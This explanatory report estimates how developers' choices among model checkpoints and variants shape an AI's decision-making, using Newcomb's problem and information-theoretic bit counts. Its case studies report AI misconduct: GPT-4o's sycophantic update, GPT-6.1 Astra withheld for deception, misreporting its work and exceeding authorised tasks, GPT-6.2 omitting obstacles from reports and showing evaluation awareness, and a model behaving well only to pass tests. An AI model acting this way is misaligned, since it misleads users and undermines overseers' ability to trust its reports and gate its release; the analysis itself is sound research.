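# How Much Developers' Choice Among Model Checkpoints Shapes an AI's Decision Theory

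## Checkpoints, variants and the two ways behaviour is selected

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights in many small steps. Developers usually save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, as training goes on, and repeat parts of the work with other settings or data. They then test the results and release one model or a few. A variant is any candidate they could pick, however it differs from the others.

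Developers routinely pick among model variants, and this is selection in roughly the breeder's sense, since a trait that helps a variant pass the tests will be more common among released models than among trained ones. The trait of interest here is how a model decides when others treat it according to what they expect it to do. Philosophers have argued since 1969 about how a rational agent should act in such cases, and their two main answers are causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT). A model need not hold either theory, but its dispositions, meaning what it would do across a range of situations, including ones it has not met, may fit one better than the other. How far a developer's choice can shift these dispositions depends on how narrow the choice is and which behaviour it happens to favour.

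### How a language model is produced

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole training sequence for a family of models that the Allen Institute for AI built in two sizes, with 7 billion and 32 billion weights. In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in up to 5.9 trillion tokens of text. Midtraining follows, on 100 billion tokens that the team picked to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge. In a further stage, on 50 or 100 billion tokens, the model learns to handle long documents. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not yet behave like an assistant.

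Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. In direct preference optimization (DPO), it learns from pairs of answers, one better than the other. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, receives a reward for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat what earned high rewards. The order varies between developers. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists OLMo 2 7B as having gone through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning in that order, while Apertus 1.5 8B had reinforcement learning before DPO and a final alignment stage after DPO. Developers can also train several lines of models from one base. The OLMo 3 7B base has one line for explicit reasoning, another for conversation, and a third that uses reinforcement learning without SFT.

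Variants also come from random seeds and hyperparameters. A random seed is the number that fixes a run's chance elements, such as the order of the data, and two runs that differ only in their seeds end with different weights. Hyperparameters are settings that developers choose before a run, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. Ettinger and colleagues ran each post-training stage several times, sweeping over (trying several values of) the learning rate and other hyperparameters. For the midtraining of the 32B model, they made two parallel runs, merged the resulting models, and used evaluations to decide on the final checkpoints. They based many of their earlier decisions on much smaller models, whose scores can be near chance and differ by little more than noise. Those decisions selected a training recipe rather than a set of weights, so they affect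 the large model's behaviour only to the extent that the recipe produces the same traits in it.

Saved checkpoints are plentiful. Each model in the Pythia family, which researchers use to study training, has 154 public checkpoints. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) lists them as step 0, ten steps that double from 1 to 512, and every 1,000th step from 1,000 to 143,000. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) saved the weights of a small OLMo 2 model every 1,000 updates in midtraining and supervised fine-tuning, every 500 in direct preference optimisation, and every 200 steps in reinforcement learning.

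A developer's choice of checkpoint can matter a good deal, because later checkpoints are not always better. *How2Everything* (2026) tracks OLMo 2 models on a benchmark of how-to instructions. The 1-billion-weight model scored 1.59 at the end of pretraining, 6.39 after midtraining and 5.96 after post-training. The 7-billion-weight model went from 10.43 to 22.29 and then to 27.36. A developer who cared only about this benchmark would keep the smaller model's midtraining checkpoint and the larger model's post-training checkpoint. Nobody releases an assistant based on one such score, but the example shows how the choice of measure affects which weights a developer keeps.

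Almost all of this detail comes from fully open projects. Developers of open-weight models publish a final checkpoint but not the candidates they discarded. The public record is therefore a good guide to the kinds of choice that exist, but it gives little evidence of how many candidates a large commercial developer considers.

### Inner loop and outer loop

The inner loop is training that changes one model's weights step by step. Reinforcement learning is the example that matters most below. The essay *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* treats reinforcement learning as a kind of selection inside a single network, in which computations that lead to rewarded behaviour gain influence over what the model does and others lose it.

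The outer loop is the choice, by people or an algorithm, among whole models after some inner-loop training. It determines which weights are kept without changing them. Standard advice to public bodies includes this step. For example, in the Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 24*, the Australian government asks its agencies to assess a pool of trained models against acceptance metrics, select one, and document why.

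How such a choice goes in practice can be untidy. The developers of a Tamil-first language model, in *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), fixed their rule before the pilot runs. A checkpoint was eligible if

- its translation scores were within 1.0 point of an earlier reference checkpoint's in both directions,
- it made no errors on test questions about its identity and about crises, and
- its tool-use score was no lower than the reference checkpoint's.

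The team planned to choose, among eligible checkpoints, the earliest one that scored within 2 points of the best on a chat test. No checkpoint was eligible. Those from step 700 to step 1,029 failed only one item, an identity test in which each accepted a user's false claim that it had earlier said it was Gemma, a different model. The team waived the item, which made step 700 the finalist under the rule. A manual review gave mixed results, and the first author later chose the release checkpoint. The released model still fails the waived item. Anyone estimating the effect of selection from the written rule alone would wrongly conclude that it removed this trait, and would miss the human decisions to waive the item and to choose the release checkpoint.

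A release gate is a narrower kind of outer loop in which evaluations determine whether a model passes and is deployed. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* says AI companies typically look at some signal held out from training before they decide, such as test results, inspection of the network's internals, or conversations with the model. This general description doesn't include how many models any company turned back.

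### Newcomb's problem

Robert Nozick published the problem in 1969 and named it after the physicist William Newcomb, who devised it. An agent faces two boxes. A transparent one holds $1,000. An opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Beforehand, a reliable predictor has forecast the choice and has put the million in the opaque box only if the forecast was one-boxing. The agent knows all this, and nothing can now change what the boxes hold. The payoffs, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* sets them out, are these:

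| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

CDT recommends the act with the best causal effects. The agent's choice cannot change what is already in the opaque box, and taking both boxes pays $1,000 more in either column of the table. So CDT recommends taking both, however accurate the predictor is.

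EDT recommends the act that would be the best news, counting what the act reveals about the world. Taking one box is strong evidence that the predictor foresaw it and that the million is there. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) calculates the expected values. If the predictor is right with probability R whichever choice the agent makes, one-boxing has an expected value of R × $1,000,000, and two-boxing has $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000. At R = 0.9 that comes to $900,000 against $101,000. EDT prefers one box as soon as R exceeds 0.5005, which is barely better than a coin toss. This threshold is useful for thinking about real evaluators because it shows that the two theories can recommend different choices even when the predictor is far from perfect.

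The dispute over who is right is still open. Defenders of one-boxing point out that one-boxers end up rich. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, note that with a predictor who is right 99% of the time, EDT agents almost always leave as millionaires and CDT agents almost never do. Defenders of CDT answer that the set-up rewards irrationality, and that a one-boxer who found the million would have left with more by taking both boxes. Neal agrees with them for any predictor that people could build with present technology.

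The two sides can partly agree, and that agreement matters more here than their dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a follower of CDT can accept that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box before the predictor makes its prediction, but still hold that one-boxing is irrational once the boxes are full. Someone who shapes or picks an agent in advance therefore faces a different problem from the agent who later chooses. A developer choosing among variants is picking an agent in advance in this sense, provided that someone later acts as the predictor.

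### Ratifiable policies and policy-level behaviour

A policy is the rule, possibly random, that maps a model's situations to its actions. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor forecasts the policy. If the policy one-boxes with probability p, the opaque box is full with probability p. The paper uses small round payoffs, but the usual dollar amounts lead to the same conclusion.

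If an agent one-boxes half the time, the opaque box is full half the time, so one-boxing pays $500,000 on average and two-boxing pays $501,000. Two-boxing pays $1,000 more whatever the agent's probability p of one-boxing. A policy is ratifiable if every action it takes is best, given that others already expect that policy. Always two-boxing is ratifiable, because when the predictor expects it, the opaque box is empty, and two-boxing pays $1,000 while one-boxing pays nothing. Always one-boxing is not ratifiable, because an agent whom the predictor expects to one-box would get $1,001,000 by taking both boxes. Any mixture of the two also fails, because it sometimes takes the worse act. Always two-boxing is therefore the only ratifiable policy in this problem.

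In Newcomb's problem, always two-boxing is the policy with the lowest average income. A policy that one-boxes with probability p earns an average of p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000, which rises from $1,000 for constant two-boxing to $1,000,000 for constant one-boxing. Policy-level behaviour means following the policy with the best overall results, counting how others respond to that policy, even where a single act could do better, so in this problem it means one-boxing.

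EDT gives the same advice for a different reason, since it ranks individual acts, not policies, by what they indicate about the outcome. MacDermott and colleagues describe a variant where the two disagree. Both boxes are transparent, so the agent already sees whether the million is there, and EDT recommends taking both. One-boxing in the standard problem therefore does not show whether a model follows EDT.

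### How one score can favour two behaviours

Suppose now that the training score is dollars won. An inner loop that compares acts will try one-boxing and two-boxing under the model's current policy. The two-boxing attempts earn $1,000 more, so the loop makes two-boxing more likely. The predictor then fills the opaque box less often. Income drops, but two-boxing still earns $1,000 more than one-boxing, so the next update makes two-boxing more likely again. Bell and colleagues prove that if a learner estimates the value of each act, any policy it settles on must be ratifiable.

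An outer loop compares the total earnings of different variants. Suppose one variant one-boxes with probability 0.2 and another with probability 0.6, and the predictor assesses each separately. They earn $200,800 and $600,400 on average, so a developer who keeps the higher earner keeps the one that one-boxes more. An inner loop uses the same dollar score to rank acts within one policy, whereas the outer loop uses it to rank policies. Bell and colleagues point to earlier work on learners that assign values directly to policies and end up with the best of those they consider.

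The outer loop has this effect only when each variant's score already includes the predictor's response to that variant. If the tester instead fills the opaque box half the time for every variant, the same two variants earn $500,800 and $500,400, with the higher score going to the one that two-boxes more often. Most benchmarks work this way, since their questions are the same for every model. The variants must also differ to begin with, because if every candidate two-boxes, the selected one will too.

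Release decisions can also work against training in a looser sense, by using a second measure that selects against a trait training reinforced. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* gives the example of an "honest test", in which developers credibly offer a model high reward for harmful behaviour. A model that seeks reward accepts the offer, and the developers then try to remove that propensity before deployment. A model that seeks to be deployed declines, so the test can also let through a model that behaves well in order to pass. The essay bases this argument on incentives and offers no measurements. A follow-up from May 2026, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, adds that nearly identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment, depending on what motivated it. It also concedes that the behavioural selection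 model leaves out how an AI's own reflection affects its motivations.

### The steps of the estimate

To estimate how strongly a developer's choosing favours one kind of decision-making, the work runs in this order.

1. List every point at which the developer picks among variants, and count the candidates at each. Informal choices and waivers belong on the list.
2. Convert each choice into bits of selection. A choice that keeps a fraction f of the candidates supplies log2(1/f) bits, so keeping one model out of eight supplies three.
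3. Convert the bits into a shift in the disposition. This depends on how much the variants differ in it and how closely it tracks the score that decides.
4. Work out which policy the inner loop favours and which the outer loop favours.
5. Check the reasoning against experiments on selection among whole models and on ordinary training.
6. Ask whether the evaluators are Newcomb-like predictors, whose treatment of a model depends on what it is disposed to do and is fixed before it acts. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, complicates the answer.
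7. Test the estimate on a real release process, by comparing the variants that the developer kept with those it dropped.

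## Where developers choose among models, and from how many

Each entry in the inventory needs to cover who chooses, what score they use, how many candidates they choose from, and what happens to the candidates they reject. For commercial models, the number of candidates is the hardest to find. Of the three cases below, outside researchers reported it for one, and the public accounts of the other two don't include it.

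What happens to rejected models affects how lasting the selection is. Culling an animal ends its line, but a developer can still train a rejected model further, average its weights into another model, or train a successor on data it gathered. Some of its traits may then reach users even though the model itself never does.

### Choices made during training

Developers usually make their earliest choices through small-scale ablations, in which they train small models that differ in one ingredient, such as a source of data, and compare their benchmark scores. They put the better ingredient into the recipe for the large model and don't develop the small models further. For these choices, which were common early in the work on Olmo 3, the relevant count is the number of recipes the team compared.

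A hyperparameter sweep does produce full candidates, and each additional setting varied multiplies their number. If a team tries every combination of four learning rates, three data mixtures and two seeds, it has 24 runs, and it starts the next stage from the one with the best benchmark scores. If it repeats the sweep at that stage, the inventory should list two choices of one from 24. Listing one choice from 48 would understate the selection, because the second choice is made among models trained from the first winner. The entry for Olmo 3 would read "several runs at each post-training stage".

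Repeated runs with different seeds count as a choice among models only if the team drops some of them because of their scores. If a team repeats a run to measure how much scores vary by chance, and would have continued with any of the resulting models, it has not chosen among them.

Neighbouring checkpoints share nearly all their training and tend to behave alike, so the 154 saved from a Pythia model offer far fewer real alternatives than 154 separate training runs would. Most early checkpoints are also too weak to consider releasing. *Agaram 2.5B*, for example, describes a choice from a much narrower range.

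Merging combines the weights of several models into one, usually by averaging them. Both midtraining runs of the 32B Olmo 3 model went into its merge, so neither was discarded. A team still selects among models if it builds several merges and keeps the best, or compares a merge with the models that went into it and keeps whichever scores highest. Anyone estimating the effect of selection therefore needs to know how many merges the team evaluated, as well as how many models went into each.

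### Meta's private variants before Llama 4

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, write that developers typically end development with several candidate models that differ in post-training or hyperparameters. The candidates have similar overall performance, but each is better at some tasks, so picking the official model means compromising across many evaluations. A clear lead on a prominent leaderboard can tip the decision.

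Chatbot Arena, the leaderboard they studied, is a public website where a visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into an Arena Score using the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that one model beats another depends on the gap between their scores. On the usual scale, a 400-point gap means ten-to-one odds in favor of the higher-scoring model, and a 40-point gap means it wins about 56% of the votes that aren't ties.

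Some developers could test several variants on the Arena under aliases and publish only the score of the one they preferred. The Arena had not announced this policy. To find out how much developers used it, Singh and colleagues collected random battles from January to March 2025 and counted the private models they could trace to each company. Meta had 27, all from March, just before the release of Llama 4. Google had 10, most of them Gemini models. Reka, a small startup, had one, and academic laboratories had none. Meta had another 16 on the Arena's separate vision leaderboard, which brought its total to 43.

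Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which develops models and submits them to the Arena. They began the study after noticing that one of their own models appeared in fewer battles than commercial rivals. So they have a stake in the dispute, although the count of aliases doesn't depend on their view of it.

The number of candidates for any one Llama 4 model could be higher than 27, because the researchers saw only a sample of battles and call their count conservative. It could also be lower, because Llama 4 was a family of models and the variants may not all have been candidates for the same one. Two aliases can also share the same weights, since Singh and colleagues entered one model twice as an experiment. They had no access to the final scores of Meta's variants, so they could not check whether Meta chose the highest scorer.

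They also note that the version on the public leaderboard may not be the one customers can use. If the two differ, the contest selected the leaderboard entry and had no direct effect on the model most people received. An estimator who describes the released Llama 4 weights as "one from 27" is therefore assuming that they were the version selected, which the count doesn't establish.

#### How much of a winning score is luck

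A variant's Arena Score reflects both its underlying strength and the luck of which votes it received. Singh and colleagues show that if a developer tests at least two variants and their scores vary at all, the highest score is expected to be above the expected score of a single submission, even if the variants are equally good.

They tested this on the Arena by submitting two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. A developer who published the higher score would have moved up the leaderboard without changing its model. The team then submitted two different checkpoints of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both finalists by internal measures. These scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between. The margins of error, roughly 20 to 30 points either way, overlap in both tests. Some of the 38-point gap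 between the finalists may be real, but a single comparison can't show how much.

The team also simulated a family of variants with an average score of 1,200 and raised the number tested from 0 to 50. The best score rose with the number of variants, but the paper reports the gain inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. The simulation is therefore better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. In another simulation, a developer with a weaker family of models outranked one with a stronger family by publishing the best of several variants, while the stronger developer submitted only one model.

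The estimate has to exclude score differences that come from luck, because selection changes a released model only to the extent that the variants really differ. If a leaderboard places identical copies 17 points apart, developers who use it to choose between similar variants will often be choosing more or less at random.

#### What the losing variants leave behind

A developer that serves its own models to the Arena receives every prompt that visitors send to those models. In Cohere's experiment, serving three variants instead of one raised the share of prompts collected from 5.9% to 19.4%. These prompts are useful for training. When Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a model on a fixed budget, raising the share of Arena data in the mixture from zero to 70% increased its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%.

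They don't show that Meta trained on prompts collected by its losing variants. But any developer with this access could do so, and a rejected variant would then affect later models through data, even if nobody used its weights again. This influence would be much weaker than that of reused weights, because the prompts contain only what visitors asked. The variant's own dispositions would carry over only if the developer also trained on its answers.

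Singh and colleagues recommend setting a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time per developer, and permanently publishing every score. Publishing every score would be more useful for estimating the effect of selection, because the losing scores show how much the candidates differed as well as how many there were.

### User approval and the GPT-4o update

In April 2025, a faulty update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, passed checks that included an A/B test, a live comparison in which some users get a new model while others keep the current one. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic: it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

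OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since launching the model in May 2024, each with new post-training. Staff often tested many small adjustments to the training process separately, combined them into one model, and then evaluated that model for launch. OpenAI therefore had two choices to make, which adjustments to use and whether to launch the combined model. The five updates include only models that passed, and in its post-mortem OpenAI didn't report how many options it had for either choice or how many combined models it had previously rejected.

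Developers who test adjustments separately can miss an unwanted trait that each adjustment increases only slightly but the combination increases a lot. OpenAI's early assessment was that something like this happened with its April update, which included changes to how the model used feedback, memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

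The combined model then went through the launch review, which drew on several kinds of evidence:

- Offline evaluations scored it on fixed sets of questions about mathematics, coding, chat and personality.
- Internal experts spent time talking to it, in what the company informally calls "vibe checks".
- Safety evaluations checked mainly for direct harm by malicious users, and these could block a launch.
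- In the A/B test, the company compared thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.

OpenAI also had evaluations for hallucination and deception, but used them more to track progress than to block a launch. None of its launch evaluations tracked sycophancy.

The offline results generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, although none of them explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the test results and launched the model.

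The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear something was wrong. That night, OpenAI staff changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday they began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to the company's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

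The case shows how a release decision can fail to correct a problem introduced in training. OpenAI used user approval both as part of the reward in training and as part of the evidence for launch. If training makes a model more agreeable because users reward agreeableness, an A/B test that measures user approval is likely to favour the same change. A release decision can counter a trait that training strengthened only if it uses a measure on which that trait does badly. Here the only such measure was the testers' unease, which OpenAI overruled. The company did not publish an experiment that isolates the effect of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so its account of the cause is an informed judgement.

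The rollback was another choice, this time between two models and based on evidence from live use. OpenAI removed the update from ChatGPT but didn't say in its post-mortem what happened to the weights. It promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible grounds for blocking future launches, even when the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B results looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models before launch, which could give it another opportunity to choose among models.

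### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. It had planned to release the model in October in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor. In some tests, it did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and on how it reported its work to users.

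These are judgements about dispositions, which OpenAI had been testing for. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the previous model, has sections on whether the model obeys restrictions and warnings, whether it deceives users about coding work, and how it behaves when its search tool is broken. It also covers external evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception. Such scores measure something much closer to the trait an estimator cares about than an Arena Score does.

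The number of candidates is harder to establish. Neither Rai nor the later press coverage of GPT-6.2 gives a count of internal variants. A gate of this kind compares one model with a standard, so the relevant figure is the share of models that pass. OpenAI has publicly named three Astra models in this series, GPT-6, GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2, and released the first and third. That share, two out of three, comes from a very small sample, and the true share would be lower if OpenAI also rejected candidates it never named.

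The decision also applied to one model in a wider family. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra* presents a cheaper model from the same generation and compares its price with GPT-6.1 Sol's. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists further documents for GPT-6 Cyber and for October 2026 updates to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Each release and update needs its own entry, because a model's failure for one release or update is little evidence of how many candidates competed for the others.

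#### Whether the rejected model has descendants

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, fifty days after announcing that it would hold back GPT-6.1. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had briefly paused training its most capable systems and had recently resumed, after cutting off the models' internet access. The article does not say what OpenAI trained the new model from. OpenAI probably did not start from scratch after holding back GPT-6.1, given the short gap, but it may already have had another model in training.

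What the rejection selected against depends on which weights OpenAI used to start GPT-6.2. If OpenAI continued from the finished GPT-6.1 weights, the rejection led to more training of the same model, and dispositions that no test caught could have passed to GPT-6.2. If OpenAI returned to the same base model and repeated post-training, GPT-6.2 would share what pretraining instilled, but traits that arose in GPT-6.1's post-training would have to arise again. The rejection would have removed all of GPT-6.1's weights from the line only if OpenAI used a separately trained base model, and even then the two models could share data and much of the training recipe. An inventory should therefore record the parent of every candidate, and it has to list GPT-6.2 Astra's as unknown.

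GPT-6.2's behaviour is a partial check on what the gate achieved. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the highlights of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which say that GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations. But both were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. This weakness is related to one of OpenAI's reasons for holding back GPT-6.1, which was that it reported its work poorly. Because the comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, the last Astra model released before GPT-6.2, it doesn't show whether GPT-6.2 improved on the rejected model.

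GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, which makes any score at the gate harder to interpret.

In the system card, OpenAI reports that both new models had become easier to jailbreak, meaning that users could more easily get around their safeguards. OpenAI adjusted which high-risk requests the models refuse and released the models, and thezvi describes the problem as partly mitigated. A repair prompted by a test shapes the released model but doesn't reduce the number of candidates, so an estimator should list it separately from choices that discard a model.

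### The choice points side by side

The table gives published numbers where the works and cases above supply them.

| Choice point | Who chooses | Number of candidates | Score used | Fate of rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small-scale ablations | Research team | Number of recipes compared; "many" small adjustments in a GPT-4o update, with no figure | Benchmarks on small models, or a separate test of each change | The recipe omits the losing ingredient; small models go no further |
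| Hyperparameter sweeps | Team running the stage | Several runs per post-training stage for Olmo 3 | Benchmarks for that stage | No descendants unless the team merges or reuses them |
| Seeds | Team running the stage | Number of repeated runs that the team would drop on score | Same as for sweeps | Same as for sweeps |
| Checkpoint picking | Developers; the first author for *Agaram 2.5B* | Up to every saved checkpoint, though neighbours are much alike | Benchmarks, pass-or-fail questions, manual review | Often stay on file, and can be a starting point for more training |
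| Merging | Training team | Two runs in one merge for Olmo 3 32B; the number of merges compared is a separate count | Evaluations of the merged model | Parents contribute weights to the merge |
| Post-training variants on a leaderboard | Developer, using visitors' votes | 27 private models for Meta, or 43 with the vision leaderboard; 10 for Google | Arena Score | Scores can stay private; prompts can serve as training data |
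| Live A/B test | Developer, using users' responses | GPT-4o: the update against the current model; earlier candidates undisclosed in the post-mortem | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences, usage | OpenAI withdrew the update after launch; later use of its weights unknown |
| Release gate | Company decision-makers | One model against a standard; two of three named Astra models passed; internal variants unknown | Safety and alignment tests, including scope and honest reporting | OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra; it may be an ancestor of GPT-6.2 Astra |

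## How many bits each choice contributes

Each bit of selection halves the number of candidates, so keeping a fraction f of them takes log2(1/f) bits, which is one bit for a half and two for a quarter. Bits from successive cuts add, so a team that keeps half its candidates and then a quarter of the remainder has kept an eighth, using three bits of selection.

Picking one of n candidates keeps 1/n of them, which contributes log2 n bits. Picking one of 16 contributes 4 bits, and picking one of 100 contributes about 6.6. Release gates usually contribute much less because most models that reach them pass. A gate that passes nine in ten models contributes about 0.15 bits, and one that passes half contributes 1 bit.

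Doubling the number of candidates adds only one bit, so undisclosed counts affect an estimate fairly little. If Meta published one of its 27 private variants, the choice contributed 4.75 bits, and with 54 variants it would have contributed 5.75. Estimates for gates are more sensitive to missing information. OpenAI's named Astra models had a pass rate of two in three, which implies that the gate contributed 0.58 bits, but if unnamed rejects lowered the true rate to one in ten, it contributed 3.3.

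### A stricter measure for picks

Identifying the winner takes log2 n bits, but it is usually more useful to know how much the selected models differ from those the training process tends to produce. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures this difference. It is the average logarithm of the ratio of each outcome's probability after selection to its probability before, weighted by the probabilities after selection. If selection doesn't change the probabilities, the divergence is zero.

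For a gate, the divergence is exactly log2(1/f), because every kind of model that passes becomes 1/f times as common and the rest disappear. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, an article on optimising imperfect scores, gives the same result for drawing samples until one falls in a chosen subset.

For a pick, the divergence is smaller. Give each variant a rank u between 0 and 1, the share of all the variants the process could produce that it beats. Before selection, every value of u is equally likely. The best of n falls below a given u only if all n do, which has probability u^n, so the winner's rank has density n·u^(n−1). Averaging the natural logarithm of that density over the winner's possible ranks gives

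ln n − (n−1)/n.

The result is in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms, and one nat is 1.44 bits. For n = 16 the formula gives 2.77 − 0.94 = 1.84 nats, or 2.65 bits.

This is less than 4 bits because the best of 16 random variants lands in the top sixteenth of what the process can produce only about 64% of the time. A gate that admitted only the top sixteenth would supply the full 4 bits. The shortfall is proportionally largest with two candidates, where the better one is still below the median a quarter of the time.

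| Choice | Bits to specify it | KL divergence in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Better of 2 | 1 | 0.28 |
| Best of 4 | 2 | 0.92 |
| Best of 16 | 4 | 2.65 |
| Best of 100 | 6.64 | 5.22 |
| Gate passing 9 in 10 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Gate passing 1 in 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Gate passing 1 in 16 | 4 | 4 |

The best-of-n formula is only an upper bound, although many papers have treated it as exact. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves this for choosing one of n answers generated by a single model, and the argument carries over to choosing among model variants if they are independent draws from one training process. In the paper's counterexample, two outcomes are equally likely and one is better, and the divergence never exceeds one bit however large n is. Likewise, if a developer compares 100 variants on a pass-or-fail test that half of them pass,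 the choice contributes at most one bit, because no variant can do better than pass. The formula is accurate when the n draws are unlikely to include duplicates, which for variants means that the score is fine enough to tell them apart.

The KL divergence measures how far released models differ, on average, from trained ones. The larger figure, log2 n, gives a ceiling for any particular kind of variant, because choosing the best of n can make no kind more than n times as common. If one variant in a thousand has some trait, the best of 16 will have it at most 16 times in a thousand. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) connects the two figures with a bound on the Rényi divergence, a family of measures with an adjustable setting α. Raising α gives more weight to the outcomes whose probability rose most. The bound approaches the KL formula as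 α approaches 1, and ln n as α grows without limit.

### When bits add across stages

Each stage of selection contributes bits according to the fraction it keeps of the candidates that reach it, and these bits add across stages. A team that cuts 16 variants to 4 finalists and then picks one has used 2 + 2 = 4 bits, the same as if it had picked the winner directly from the 16. If the team uses one score throughout, the KL formula should be applied once, to all 16 variants.

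Bits also add when the team creates new variation between choices. Specifying both choices in the two successive sweeps of 24 runs described earlier takes 9.2 bits, whereas specifying one choice from 48 runs would take 5.6. The two KL figures sum to 6.4 bits. This is an upper limit for the final model because the second round of training may erase some of the differences that the first choice selected.

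#### Repeated use of one score

A gate that half of all variants would pass contributes one bit on its own, but almost none if it repeats an earlier test. Suppose a team picks the best of 16 variants on a benchmark, then applies such a gate using the same benchmark. The winner fails only if all 16 variants were in the bottom half, which has a 1 in 65,536 chance of happening.

If the gate tests a property unrelated to what the benchmark rewards, half the winners fail and the gate contributes one full bit. If it penalises something the benchmark rewards, more than half fail and it contributes more than one bit. Estimating the gate's contribution therefore requires the pass rate among models that reach it. Using the pass rate for variants in general can make the estimate too high or too low.

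#### Correlated candidates

Specifying one of Pythia's 154 checkpoints takes 7.3 bits. Neighbouring checkpoints are similar, though, and if the 154 amount to about ten distinct models, the useful count is closer to log2 10, or 3.3 bits. If the candidates are identical, the divergence is zero whichever one the developer picks.

Research on overused test sets gives some indirect support for this discount. Comparing more models on one test set raises the risk of choosing one that suits those questions by luck. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) shows that this risk grows more slowly when the models make similar mistakes. Its calculations for image classifiers assume that each errs on 24.4% of images and that any two are both right or both wrong on at least 85% of them, compared with 63% if their mistakes were independent. The paper measures how many models a test set can rank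 reliably, so it does not show how many similar candidates are equivalent to one independent candidate.

#### Noisy scores

Naming the winner takes the same number of bits whether or not the score is noisy, but with a noisy score some of those bits reflect luck. When Cohere entered two identical copies of a model on Chatbot Arena, choosing the higher scorer would have taken one bit without selecting for any trait.

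Most scores are only partly informative, and their errors can reduce a choice's contribution by more than one might expect. Suppose half of all variants deserve to pass a gate, but the gate misjudges one in four. It still passes half of them, which would contribute one bit if every verdict were correct. With these errors, the share of deserving variants rises only from 50% to 75%, a divergence of 0.19 bits.

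Occasional huge errors are worse than frequent small ones. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* analyses reinforcement learning on a score that combines true value with error. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning extreme values are not rare enough, a model can reach an arbitrarily high score with no more true value than it started with. If the error is light-tailed and independent of true value, optimising the score does raise true value. When developers choose among a few dozen variants, a heavy tail might be an evaluation bug that gives one variant an enormous score, so that it wins whatever its other qualities.

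### A worked total

The following release process is invented, but each step is of a kind that developers use. The team

- trains four midtraining runs and keeps the best,
- trains 24 post-training variants from it and keeps the best,
- chooses among 20 late checkpoints of the winning run, which behave like about four distinct models,
- makes two final versions from the chosen checkpoint and keeps the one that users prefer in a live test, and
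- submits that version to a release gate that nine in ten such models pass.

| Stage | Bits to specify it | KL divergence in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Midtraining run, best of 4 | 2.00 | 0.92 |
| Post-training variant, best of 24 | 4.58 | 3.20 |
| Checkpoint, best of about 4 distinct | 2.00 | 0.92 |
| Live test, better of 2 | 1.00 | 0.28 |
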